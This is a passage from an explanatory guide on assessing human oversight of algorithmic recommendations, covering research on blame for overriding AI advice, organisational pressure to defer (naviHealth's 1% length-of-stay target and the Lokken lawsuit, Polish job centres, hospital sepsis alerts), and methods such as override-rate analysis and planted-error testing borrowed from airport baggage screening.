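In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if she made it against a recommendation. Advice therefore changes what she wants as well as what she believes about the case. Economists usually treat advice only as information, which affects choices by changing beliefs.

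Their main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail. Suppose her loss is 5 if she jails a harmless defendant, and also 5 if she releases one who goes on to commit a crime. Without a recommendation, she releases anyone whose chance of offending is at most 50%. Then a system recommends jail, and if she releases the defendant against that advice and he offends, she loses another 10. She now releases him only if the chance is at most 5/(5 + 5 + 10), or 25%. In the terms used above, V is 15 and F is 5, so she must be 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong. The recommendation may also contain real information about the defendant, which ought to change her estimate of the risk, but the extra penalty lowers the risk she will accept even if her estimate stays the same.

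McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties of this sort make people follow recommendations more and decide worse. One of their artificial examples shows how much an organisation can lose. The judge and the system each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The system recommends jail when its own number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the arithmetic comes out like this:

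- the judge alone gets 25% of cases wrong, and so does the system alone;
- a judge who treats the recommendation purely as information gets 12.5% wrong;
- a judge who will never risk releasing someone against advice, but doesn't mind jailing someone against it, gets about 19% wrong;
- a judge who will never risk a mistake against any advice gets 25% wrong, because she just follows the system.

The most frightened judge knows as much as an unafraid one but uses none of that knowledge to decide. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings the penalty does so much harm that the judge would decide better with no recommendation.

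McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the system's design. It could recommend jail less often, since that is the advice the judge fears to defy, or withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. If the system in the example answers "don't know" whenever its number falls in the middle third, errors drop from 12.5% to about 8% for the unafraid judge, and from about 19% to 11% for the judge who won't release anyone against advice. The second judge gains more because some cases now come with no advice to defy. For systems that show a risk score rather than a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding the middling scores. This can improve a frightened overseer's decisions, even though losing that information would only harm an unafraid one's.

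Withholding works only if "don't know" carries no blame, which McLaughlin and Spiess assume in the example. It would do little for the claimant with the common name, because the designer would withhold only doubtful scores, and a system that has mixed up two people's incomes is likely to produce a high score with no sign of doubt. The model also leaves out any penalty for disagreeing when the overseer is right. A judge who is certain always acts on what she knows, however large the penalty for mistakes, so the model describes hesitant overseers better than it describes a caseworker who has proof in the file that the system is wrong and signs anyway.

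McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect the extra penalty in real life. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes lead to audits and lawsuits, and a manager who hired a poor employee can explain herself more easily if the pre-employment test recommended him. The second is psychological and comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people judge results against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the overseer's reference point is the recommended action, a bad result from departing from it feels like a loss and weighs more than a good result, which feels like a gain. An overseer might therefore have a high threshold for overriding even in an office where nobody has ever punished an override, so an assessor who finds such a threshold still has to work out its cause.

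### Blame for a mistaken override

To put real numbers on V and F, somebody has to observe how people assign blame. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues did this for radiologists in a study that the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each juror read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient:

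| What the jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Contradicting a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist, but agreeing with a mistaken one didn't help much, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and feel more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes.

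If V is the share of jurors who blamed a radiologist for contradicting the AI, F is the share who blamed a radiologist for agreeing with it, and k is zero, the threshold is 72.9/(72.9 + 50.0), or about 59%, for the brain bleed and about 55% for the cancer. A radiologist with those thresholds would lean only slightly towards the AI. The calculation assumes that each kind of mistake is equally likely to end in court, that losing costs the same in both cases, and that radiologists expect jurors to decide as these jurors did.

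Disclosing the error rates lowers the blame but doesn't remove the tilt toward deferring. If jurors hear the relevant rate in both situations, the thresholds are still about 59% and 56%, because V and F fall together. Any fixed burden then matters more, so with a k of 10 on the same scale, the brain-bleed threshold would be 67% without disclosure and 71% with it. A hospital that tells a court about its AI's error rates may therefore protect its radiologists from losing lawsuits, but it has no reason to expect them to override the AI more readily.

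A deeper problem with the 59% is that no juror considered a false flag. Both shares concern a radiologist who called a scan normal when it wasn't, in one case after contradicting a flag and in the other after accepting an all-clear. But a radiologist who is thinking of dismissing a flag has to compare the blame for missing a bleed with the blame for accepting a false flag. The blame for accepting a false flag is probably small. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

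Suppose it is 10 on the jurors' scale. The threshold for dismissing a flag then rises to 88%, while the threshold for calling a scan abnormal after an all-clear falls to 17%. The 10 is invented, but any small number gives a similar split. Fear of jurors would then push the radiologist towards calling scans abnormal, whether or not the AI agrees. In a benefits office that fears paying fraudsters, caseworkers would likewise hardly ever reject a recommendation to stop payments but readily reject one to continue them. An assessor should therefore work out a separate threshold for each recommendation the system can make, because a single override rate could look healthy even if every override went against claimants.

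Two experiments about a chemotherapy decision come closer to the right comparison, because they vary whether the doctor accepts or rejects the same advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the first with 2,000 American adults, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors, in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer, for whom the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

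When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, too close to tell apart. German laypeople and German doctors showed the same broad pattern. If we treat the distance below the maximum rating of 7 as blame, the American ratings give thresholds of about 59% for standard advice and 52% for unusual advice, and the German doctors' ratings give about 64% for standard advice. These thresholds are rough, because a point on a rating scale isn't a unit of punishment. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so on balance people thought even the least popular decision was reasonable.

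How a review is done, including the order of its steps, may also matter. *Medical malpractice and AI*, from Radiology Business, reports that mock jurors reacted differently depending on how the radiologist had used the AI.

### Blame for a justified override

These doctors had all harmed a patient, but ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment on overrides that turned out well. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, of the business schools Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin, gave decision-makers an AI recommendation, which they could follow or override. A manager then set each decision-maker's bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, and others saw only one or none.

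Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had gone against the AI, even when those people's knowledge had led to a better decision and a better result. According to the press release, people responded by following the AI against their own judgement, and the decisions got worse.

A pay cut for a successful override is the fixed cost k, or something very like it. That makes this experiment more relevant than the juror study to the caseworker who is certain of the mix-up, because k is the only thing that could keep her from speaking up. The release gives no amounts, so nobody can calculate a threshold from it. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* describes what appears to be the same research and adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly. If so, V was also greater than zero.

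Managers can have good reason to mark down an employee who overrode an AI system and turned out to be right. She may have been lucky, and an employee who keeps overriding a reliable system needs correcting even if she is sometimes right. The manager also can't see everything she saw. But these reasons don't apply when she can show her evidence. If a caseworker shows her supervisor that two people have the same name but different incomes, the supervisor can't justify marking her down by saying she may have been lucky.

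Managers may be frightened too, as some were in the Polish employment offices. Gaskell notes that deferring to the machine can be a way of avoiding blame. A supervisor who has a high threshold herself has reason to impose one on her staff. Some people instead fear seeming dependent on AI, and for them k may be negative.

Losing bonus money in a laboratory experiment is a mild punishment, and it comes from a stranger. A real supervisor knows her staff and may have learned over the years whose overrides to trust, which would make k smaller for a respected caseworker. But she also controls promotions and shifts, which could make k much larger.

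### Blame for following a mistake

Overseers worry about overriding a system partly because they expect agreeing with it to protect them from blame. The legal scholar Harry Surden has described how this could work for judges. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and he commits a crime, critics will point to the score she ignored. If she goes along with the system, she can cite the score in her defense. On this account, a recommendation makes V large and F small.

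Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, put almost exactly this story to the American public. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents said how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10, and two samples with about 2,800 people between them produced this:

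- when the judge followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation, people blamed her 9% more than if she had decided alone;
- when she defied its advice to imprison him, they blamed her 6% more.

These differences are small, and Ozer and colleagues couldn't distinguish one from the other. In a third sample of 1,423 people, both effects were smaller and might have been due to chance. Advice from the algorithm also had much the same effect as advice from the probation officer. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less, so there was no sign of the shelter that Surden described.

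The third sample suggests why. People who learned that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think that she should have relied on her own judgement; as one respondent put it, judges "hold the office". People who thought so blamed her more. This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the effect that agreeing had on blame, though Ozer and colleagues warn that their method for separating such causes is fragile.

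People can also be blamed more simply because they could have intervened. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarises a series of experiments from the journal *Cognition*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. When the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use, participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The pattern was the same for surgical robots, AI that reads X-rays and automated investing. In a further experiment with 454 Americans, it held even for a car less likely to err than a human driver. Participants seemed to feel that the human had helped cause the accident and could have prevented it.

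A manual mode therefore raises F. If V is 9, k is zero and F goes from 1 to 3, the threshold drops from 90% to 75%, so an overseer who knows that people will blame her for doing nothing has more reason to act. She is still worse off than before, because the penalty for following a mistake is larger and the penalty for overriding is no smaller. People may also blame her for not using a manual mode that she had neither the time nor the skill to use. This is another example of the moral crumple zone, and it gives manufacturers a reason to include an override whether or not anyone can use it.

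### Why the results differ

The public punishes radiologists for defying AI but minds little when judges do it, possibly because a correct AI recommendation shows different things about what the radiologist and the judge could have known. When the AI finds a brain bleed, jurors learn that it could be found in the scan, and conclude that a careful radiologist would have found it. A risk score is a prediction, so a defendant's later crime shows that the prediction came true, but not that the judge could have known it would. The effect of disclosure fits this explanation, since jurors who heard that half of the AI's flags were false had less reason to treat its flag as proof that the bleed was easy to see. No experiment has yet tested the explanation directly by giving jurors and critics of judges comparable cases.

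Overseers also fare better when they can point to a standard other than the system's advice. The chemotherapy doctor who rejected unusual advice was following ordinary medical practice, while the doctor who rejected standard advice went against both the system and her profession's usual practice. People may also expect different things of different jobs. Respondents in Ozer and colleagues' study wanted the judge to use her own judgement, but a manager may think an employee's job is to use the tool the company bought.

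Average blame can also hide large differences between people. In Ozer and colleagues' third sample, the people who trusted experts most blamed a judge who defied the algorithm about 33% more than the people who trusted experts least, and blamed a judge who followed it about 17% less. The average is a fair guide to the blame a judge faces from the whole public. But a caseworker usually has one supervisor, and if that supervisor strongly trusts the system, milder reactions from other people don't reduce the caseworker's risk.

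Judges may still feel pressure to jail people, despite the finding that algorithms add little blame. Ozer and colleagues asked only about a judge who released somebody dangerous. They couldn't ask about one who jailed somebody harmless, because nobody would find out what he would have done if released. If nobody can detect that mistake, F is close to zero for a judge who accepts a recommendation to jail, and her threshold for rejecting it is close to 100%. She would feel much the same pressure to jail him without an algorithm, so removing the system or telling the public about its flaws would not relieve it.

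Overseers act on their own estimates of V, F and k, so their beliefs about blame can matter more than the blame itself. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Ozer and colleagues, citing an earlier version of her work on Kentucky's courts, report her suggestion that judges expected part of the blame for mistakes to fall on the recommendation. If that is the reason, the judges changed their decisions because they expected protection from blame that Ozer and colleagues' respondents didn't give them.

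The bonus experiment is probably the closest match for the benefits office, and the juror study is a more distant one. The caseworker answers to a manager rather than a jury. The file also clearly shows the mix-up, so once she has overridden the score she can prove she was right, and her fear must come mainly from what happens to people who override at all. A caseworker who only has a feeling that a claimant is honest is closer to the judge, because she can't prove anything, and V matters a great deal to her.

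Some of the fear of being blamed for overriding an AI fades with experience. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists surveyed worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports similar worries among radiologists in Britain's National Health Service before they started using software that prioritises chest X-rays. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think liability would be no more of a problem than before. An assessor who interviews overseers in the first weeks of a new system may therefore record a reluctance to override that won't last. If the fear is still there a year later, when everyone has seen what happens to colleagues who override, it is more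 likely to have a cause inside the organisation.

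## Look for pressure to agree inside the organisation

An organisation that wants its overseers to agree with an AI system seldom has to tell them to. It can set a target they will miss if they override often, make an override take much longer than an acceptance, or leave it to supervisors to press for agreement. Someone investigating the benefits office would therefore need several kinds of record, and each can mislead when read alone.

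| What to ask for | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that depend on the system's output, including past versions | Whether agreement has become a goal, and whether the goal has tightened | An average may leave room for exceptions |
| A demonstration of accepting and then overriding the same case | Extra screens, forms and minutes | Some extra steps make overrides better reasoned |
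| The rule on who must approve an override | Whether the overseer can decide alone | Practice may be stricter or looser than the rule |
| Pay and appraisal rules, with completed appraisals | What overriding costs in money or prospects | Supervisors may stress one measure out of many |
| Disciplinary records and managers' notes | Whether people who override get into trouble more often | Informal warnings may leave no trace |
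| Caseloads and time per case | Whether lack of time could explain the agreement | A heavy caseload and fear can occur together |
| Private interviews, including with former staff | What overseers expect to happen if they disagree | Some leavers have a grievance, and some current staff hold back |

Suppose a caseworker has 40 claims to finish in a seven-hour day, about ten minutes each. If accepting the AI's score takes one click and overriding it takes a 20-minute form, every override uses up the time for two other claims. She may accept wrong scores just to get through her list, even if she fears no one. But if her appraisal counts unfinished claims, she also has reason to fear filling in the form. An investigator should therefore read the caseload figures and the appraisal rules together.

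Disciplinary records need a comparison group. Suppose an agency has disciplined four of the 20 caseworkers who often override the AI (20%) and nine of the other 180 (5%). The frequent overriders may have made more mistakes, so someone should check a sample of their decisions before concluding that the agency punishes disagreement. An absence of disciplinary cases is even harder to interpret, because nobody would be disciplined for overriding if everyone were too afraid to do it.

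Interviews work best at the end, when the investigator can ask about particular documents. The supervisor should not choose who takes part. A caseworker may not want to say that she is afraid, but she can describe the last time she thought a score was wrong, what she did about it and what happened next. Her answer also gives the investigator a case to look up.

### naviHealth and the 1% target

naviHealth, which the American health company UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after hospital for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, follow each patient's progress. According to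 UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator may approve further days but may not refuse them. If she can't tell whether the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a physician called a medical director, who decides. If we treat the estimate as a recommendation, a coordinator overrides it when she supports a longer stay.

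Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, reported on internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth required coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101.

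The 1% target leaves very little room for longer stays. One coordinator whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients, and the software estimated a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, their stays would total 459 days, and the 1% target would allow about four and a half extra days. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14. Nursing homes' representatives told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days who had a prescription for intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. To absorb those 16 days under the 1% target, a coordinator would need about 94 patients with 17-day estimates, all of whom left exactly on time.

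Early departures make the target easier to meet. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home, and their unused days offset other patients' longer stays. A coordinator could therefore support an extension for one very sick patient without missing her target. But she couldn't do this often, and she got no credit under the target for being right about the patient.

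A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a coordinator missed it, but did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone on it alone. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. But former coordinators said that supervisors concentrated on length of stay, and that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The same written policy could fit both accounts, so an investigator needs completed appraisals as well as the appraisal form.

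The only former coordinator who gave her name, an occupational therapist, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals. The goals included length of stay and paperwork deadlines, and she said her caseload had made her fall behind. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Outsiders can't tell whether she would have kept her job if her paperwork had been on time, or if her patients had gone home sooner. Her former employer could find out by checking what happened to coordinators who filed late but met the length-of-stay target.

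Caseloads also matter because a busy coordinator may accept an estimate because she hasn't had time to form an opinion about it, rather than out of fear. The coordinator with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly and call everyone.

Ross and Herman describe several pressures that did not involve formal discipline. When employees repeatedly tried to extend stays, managers asked whether they needed retraining. A training document gave coordinators a reply for nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" The spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that too many of her patients were appealing. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so it hurt a coordinator's figures even if she had never overridden the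 algorithm. The company said it asked patients about their appeals to understand unresolved problems. An investigator who searched only for rules that mention the algorithm would miss a count of appeals, just as an investigator in the benefits office could miss a monthly target for stopped payments.

naviHealth also restricted what some of its clinical staff could approve. Until November 2023, those who handled requests for admission to rehabilitation had to send certain groups straight to a physician, including most people who already lived in nursing homes. One employee told Ross and Herman that the physicians almost always refused. The company disputed this and said that the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. Staff in that position lacked the power to approve a request, however little they feared their managers, so these restrictions are not evidence of deference out of fear.

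Fear among the coordinators would do less harm if the physicians reviewed each case afresh. UnitedHealth says they do, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Ross and Herman quote a supervisor who told staff in 2021 that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager replied that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read all of a patient's documents. Former coordinators said the physicians turned down most of their requests for longer stays. If that is true, a coordinator could have stopped asking because she thought it was pointless, and the records would look the same as if she had stopped out of fear.

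### What the Lokken lawsuit has established so far

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in a case named after Gene Lokken. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that UnitedHealth set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and dismissed those who departed from the software's projections. They cite STAT's November 2023 article for this. They later repeat the claim about discipline "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when they expect to prove something but can't yet. The lawsuit therefore isn't a second source on whether coordinators were afraid.

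In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A court could decide those claims without ruling on whether the staff were frightened.

The plaintiffs then asked for personnel records, and UnitedHealth objected. It argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse coverage, and that disciplinary files are private. It also said that the search could fail. naviHealth keeps personnel records in at least three databases and has no central store to search by keyword, so somebody would have to open each file by hand. Those files don't include managers' notes and may not include informal reprimands. An investigator should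 therefore ask for managers' notes and emails separately.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March gave the plaintiffs part of what they wanted. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee, because the plaintiffs had not shown a strong enough need for them. It did have to produce records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital, going back to November 2017. The records cover:

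- performance reviews and the expectations behind them;
- bonus pay;
- measures such as length of stay;
- disciplinary action over missed performance expectations.

The starting date matters because UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its own members only in July 2019 and wanted to exclude earlier records. The court held that changes in incentives, discipline and appraisals after that date were directly relevant, and nobody could identify those changes without the older records. An investigator in the benefits office should likewise ask for appraisals from before the office began using fraud scores. If supervisors were already marking down caseworkers who paid too many claims, the pressure would continue even if the scores were removed.

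The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Pressure on staff could explain the increase, but so could new rules or new physicians who read the old rules more strictly. The court expressly left for later the question of whether the software decides coverage.

UnitedHealth was due to produce the records by 30 March. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* (Hilton, 2026) reported that the company got another month and was still gathering employment records, which it called particularly complex. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members. Evidence-gathering was to end in March 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial around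 6 December 2027. Some of these dates may have moved, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for a 1 September hearing gave the plaintiffs an extra month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. An undated overview, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the most recent filings as mostly routine.

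UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies each of the two passages about discipline in a single sentence. The first passage also alleges the 1% target, which the company's spokesperson had discussed with STAT as a real measure. The denial need not contradict the spokesperson, because the passage alleges a target, a motive for it and a practice of punishment, and a blanket denial doesn't show which of these UnitedHealth disputes.

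| Question | Evidence reported by Ross and Herman | UnitedHealth's position | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did coordinators have a 1% target? | A document of goals for 2023 and a staff presentation | One of several measures, according to its spokesperson; in court, a general denial | None yet |
| Did missing it lead to discipline? | Former coordinators' accounts, one of them named | Appraisals consider many factors; allegation denied | None yet |
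| Did the software decide coverage? | Former staff say that physicians deferred to it | Only physicians refuse care, on Medicare's criteria | Left for later |

### Polish job centres

Documents show the pressure at naviHealth, but nobody outside the company knows how often coordinators departed from the estimates. For the Polish employment offices that the EDPS described, the rate is known, but there is little documentation of pressure. Clerks there interviewed job seekers and entered their answers into a computer, which assigned each person a profile. The clerks changed fewer than 1 profile in 100, but that proves little about oversight without some idea of how many profiles were wrong.

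The clerks' main explanation was a lack of time, although some also feared how their supervisors would react. The sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, who has studied these offices, points to policy, organisational, professional and technical factors. Fear of supervisors is one of the organisational factors, and an investigator who looked only at those would miss most of the explanation.

Policy matters because changing a profile also changed a person's entitlement to help, and the clerk might have to defend that decision to an auditor. To judge how much this influenced clerks, an investigator would need the national rules on changing profiles and any official comments on how often offices changed them. Training is one of the professional factors, because a clerk who has learned to assess people's prospects has grounds for disagreeing with a profile, whereas one who has learned only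 to fill in the questionnaire may have no opinion of her own to suppress.

An investigator should find out what the software records as an override. The profile depended on the answers the clerk entered. If she disliked the result and the software let her go back, she could change an answer to get a different profile, and the statistics would show agreement. An overseer who is afraid to override the system openly has a particular reason to do this. The investigator could look for interviews in which somebody edited the answers after seeing the profile, and ask clerks privately whether they ever did so.

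Local managers discouraged or prohibited changes in some offices but not in others. Since the law and the software were the same everywhere, comparing offices can help separate local pressure from other causes. Suppose clerks in two offices each deal with 300 job seekers, but those in the first change 0.2% of profiles and those in the second change 3%. Lack of time can't easily explain the gap, but local management might. Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator would have to check that the two offices serve similar people and train their clerks in the same way.

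Some managers banned changes. This took away the authority that the law gave clerks, so a ban isn't evidence that the clerks were afraid. Other managers disapproved of changes without banning them, which left clerks to guess what would happen to them if they made one. In both kinds of office, an investigator should ask what the manager's superiors measured, because these managers feared scrutiny too.

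### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Many American hospitals use software to check patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that she had been sure an alert for a patient with leukaemia was wrong. The hospital's rules called for a blood test, and she drew the blood. She said that she could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and that she would face disciplinary action if she turned out to be mistaken.

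By her account, she deferred out of fear. The approval step would also have taken up her time even if she was right, which made accepting the alert even more attractive.

The hospitals have a reasonable case. They generally describe such alerts as a prompt for clinicians, who remain responsible for the patient's care. Requiring a doctor's approval doesn't necessarily reflect special deference to software, since nurses already carry out many treatments on doctors' orders. A high bar for overriding may also be right for the patient, because missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test, and even experienced nurses are sometimes sure but wrong.

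This defence is weaker when the treatment can do harm. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, has described an alert for a patient who turned out to be on dialysis. The protocol called for a large amount of intravenous fluid, which can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys don't work. Hart objected, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. A doctor then stepped in and changed the treatment.

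Hart did not defer, so his case is evidence of pressure but not of fear. The oversight worked only because a doctor was nearby and took his side. The software was not the only source of the pressure. Medicare checks whether hospitals give standard sepsis treatment on time, which gives managers a reason to insist on the protocol whether a computer or a colleague raised the alarm. An investigator should therefore ask whether the hospital counts a justified departure from the protocol as a failure, because if it does, every nurse who makes one worsens her ward's figures.

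The hospital's records should also show when each alert appeared, when the nurse called a doctor and when the doctor answered. A rule that requires a doctor's approval makes it harder to override an alert if doctors take 40 minutes to call back at night than if they call back within two minutes. Disciplinary files would show whether the hospital had ever punished a nurse for a mistaken override, and whether it treated nurses who followed a false alert any differently.

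Surveys by nurses' unions are weak evidence of how common such experiences are. National Nurses United, a large American union, surveyed more than 2,000 nurses in 2024 and reported widespread distrust of their employers' use of AI. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, so the percentages can't be applied to nurses in general. Nurses can also distrust an algorithm and still feel free to override it, so the level of distrust doesn't show how many comply out of fear. A more useful survey would ask every nurse on a ward whether, in the past month, she had followed an alert she thought was wrong, and why.

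### How strong the evidence of fear is

The naviHealth documents are the best evidence of pressure in these cases, because managers wrote them to direct their staff, with no reporter or court in mind. The evidence about motives is thinner. For the article on the 1% target, Ross and Herman interviewed three former employees of a company that now has about 2,000 coordinators and similar staff. Two of them wanted to stay anonymous because they feared professional and legal consequences for discussing confidential matters with the press, not for extending a patient's stay. Their comments about the work itself are more relevant. They said that deciding on extra care too often meant choosing between their job performance and their conscience.

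The Polish evidence about behaviour covers a whole country, but fear was only one of several causes and probably not the largest, so the 99% of profiles left unchanged is not a measure of intimidation. Beebe's account is the clearest about motive but has the narrowest base, one nurse and one alert. It doesn't establish how often the hospital enforced its rule, or whether her colleagues understood the rule the same way.

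The coordinators' personnel files could change this ranking. If coordinators whose patients stayed too long lost bonuses or jobs more often than equally competent colleagues, their fear was well founded. If they did not, the threat may have been weaker than they believed, though believing in it could still have changed their decisions. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because according to UnitedHealth the files may not contain the informal reprimands.

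## Test whether the overseer catches errors

Personnel files may show that an office punishes overrides, but they don't show how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers let through. If an assessor asked for that number, most offices would probably offer their override rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject, which is easy to calculate but hard to interpret.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether caseworkers correct the system's errors. Suppose they override 1% of recommendations. If the system is wrong about 1% of claims, they could be correcting every mistake. But if it is wrong about 10%, and fear of blame keeps them from correcting any but the most blatant mistakes, they let nine errors in ten through. The Polish clerks' override rate of less than 1% was therefore weak evidence of how well they caught errors.

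Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides, known as her hit rate, and let M be the share of right ones that she overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = eH + (1 − e)M.

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the overseer overrides 20% of its wrong recommendations and 1% of its right ones, her override rate is 2.9%. She would have the same rate if the system were wrong 2% of the time and she overrode 97% of its wrong recommendations and 1% of its right ones.

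A minimum quota for overrides would make matters worse. A caseworker who had to override 10% of recommendations could reject every tenth one without reading it. If the system is wrong about 1,000 claims in 10,000, she would correct about 100 of those errors and reverse about 900 correct decisions, so errors would rise from 1,000 to about 1,800. A caseworker who fears blame would more likely fill her quota with overrides her supervisor wouldn't mind, such as stopping payments that the system recommended continuing.

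### What airports do

To find H, an assessor needs cases where somebody already knows that the recommendation is wrong. One way to get such cases is to plant errors in the overseer's ordinary work and see whether she catches them.

Airports have tested whether baggage screeners catch threats for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, a message immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the added image disappears and she checks the bag again.

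In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport were shown over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items, but they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

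Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The effect on scores seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), which reports a later experiment, estimated that removing the one flaw that made threats easier to spot would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

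### Choosing the errors and the number

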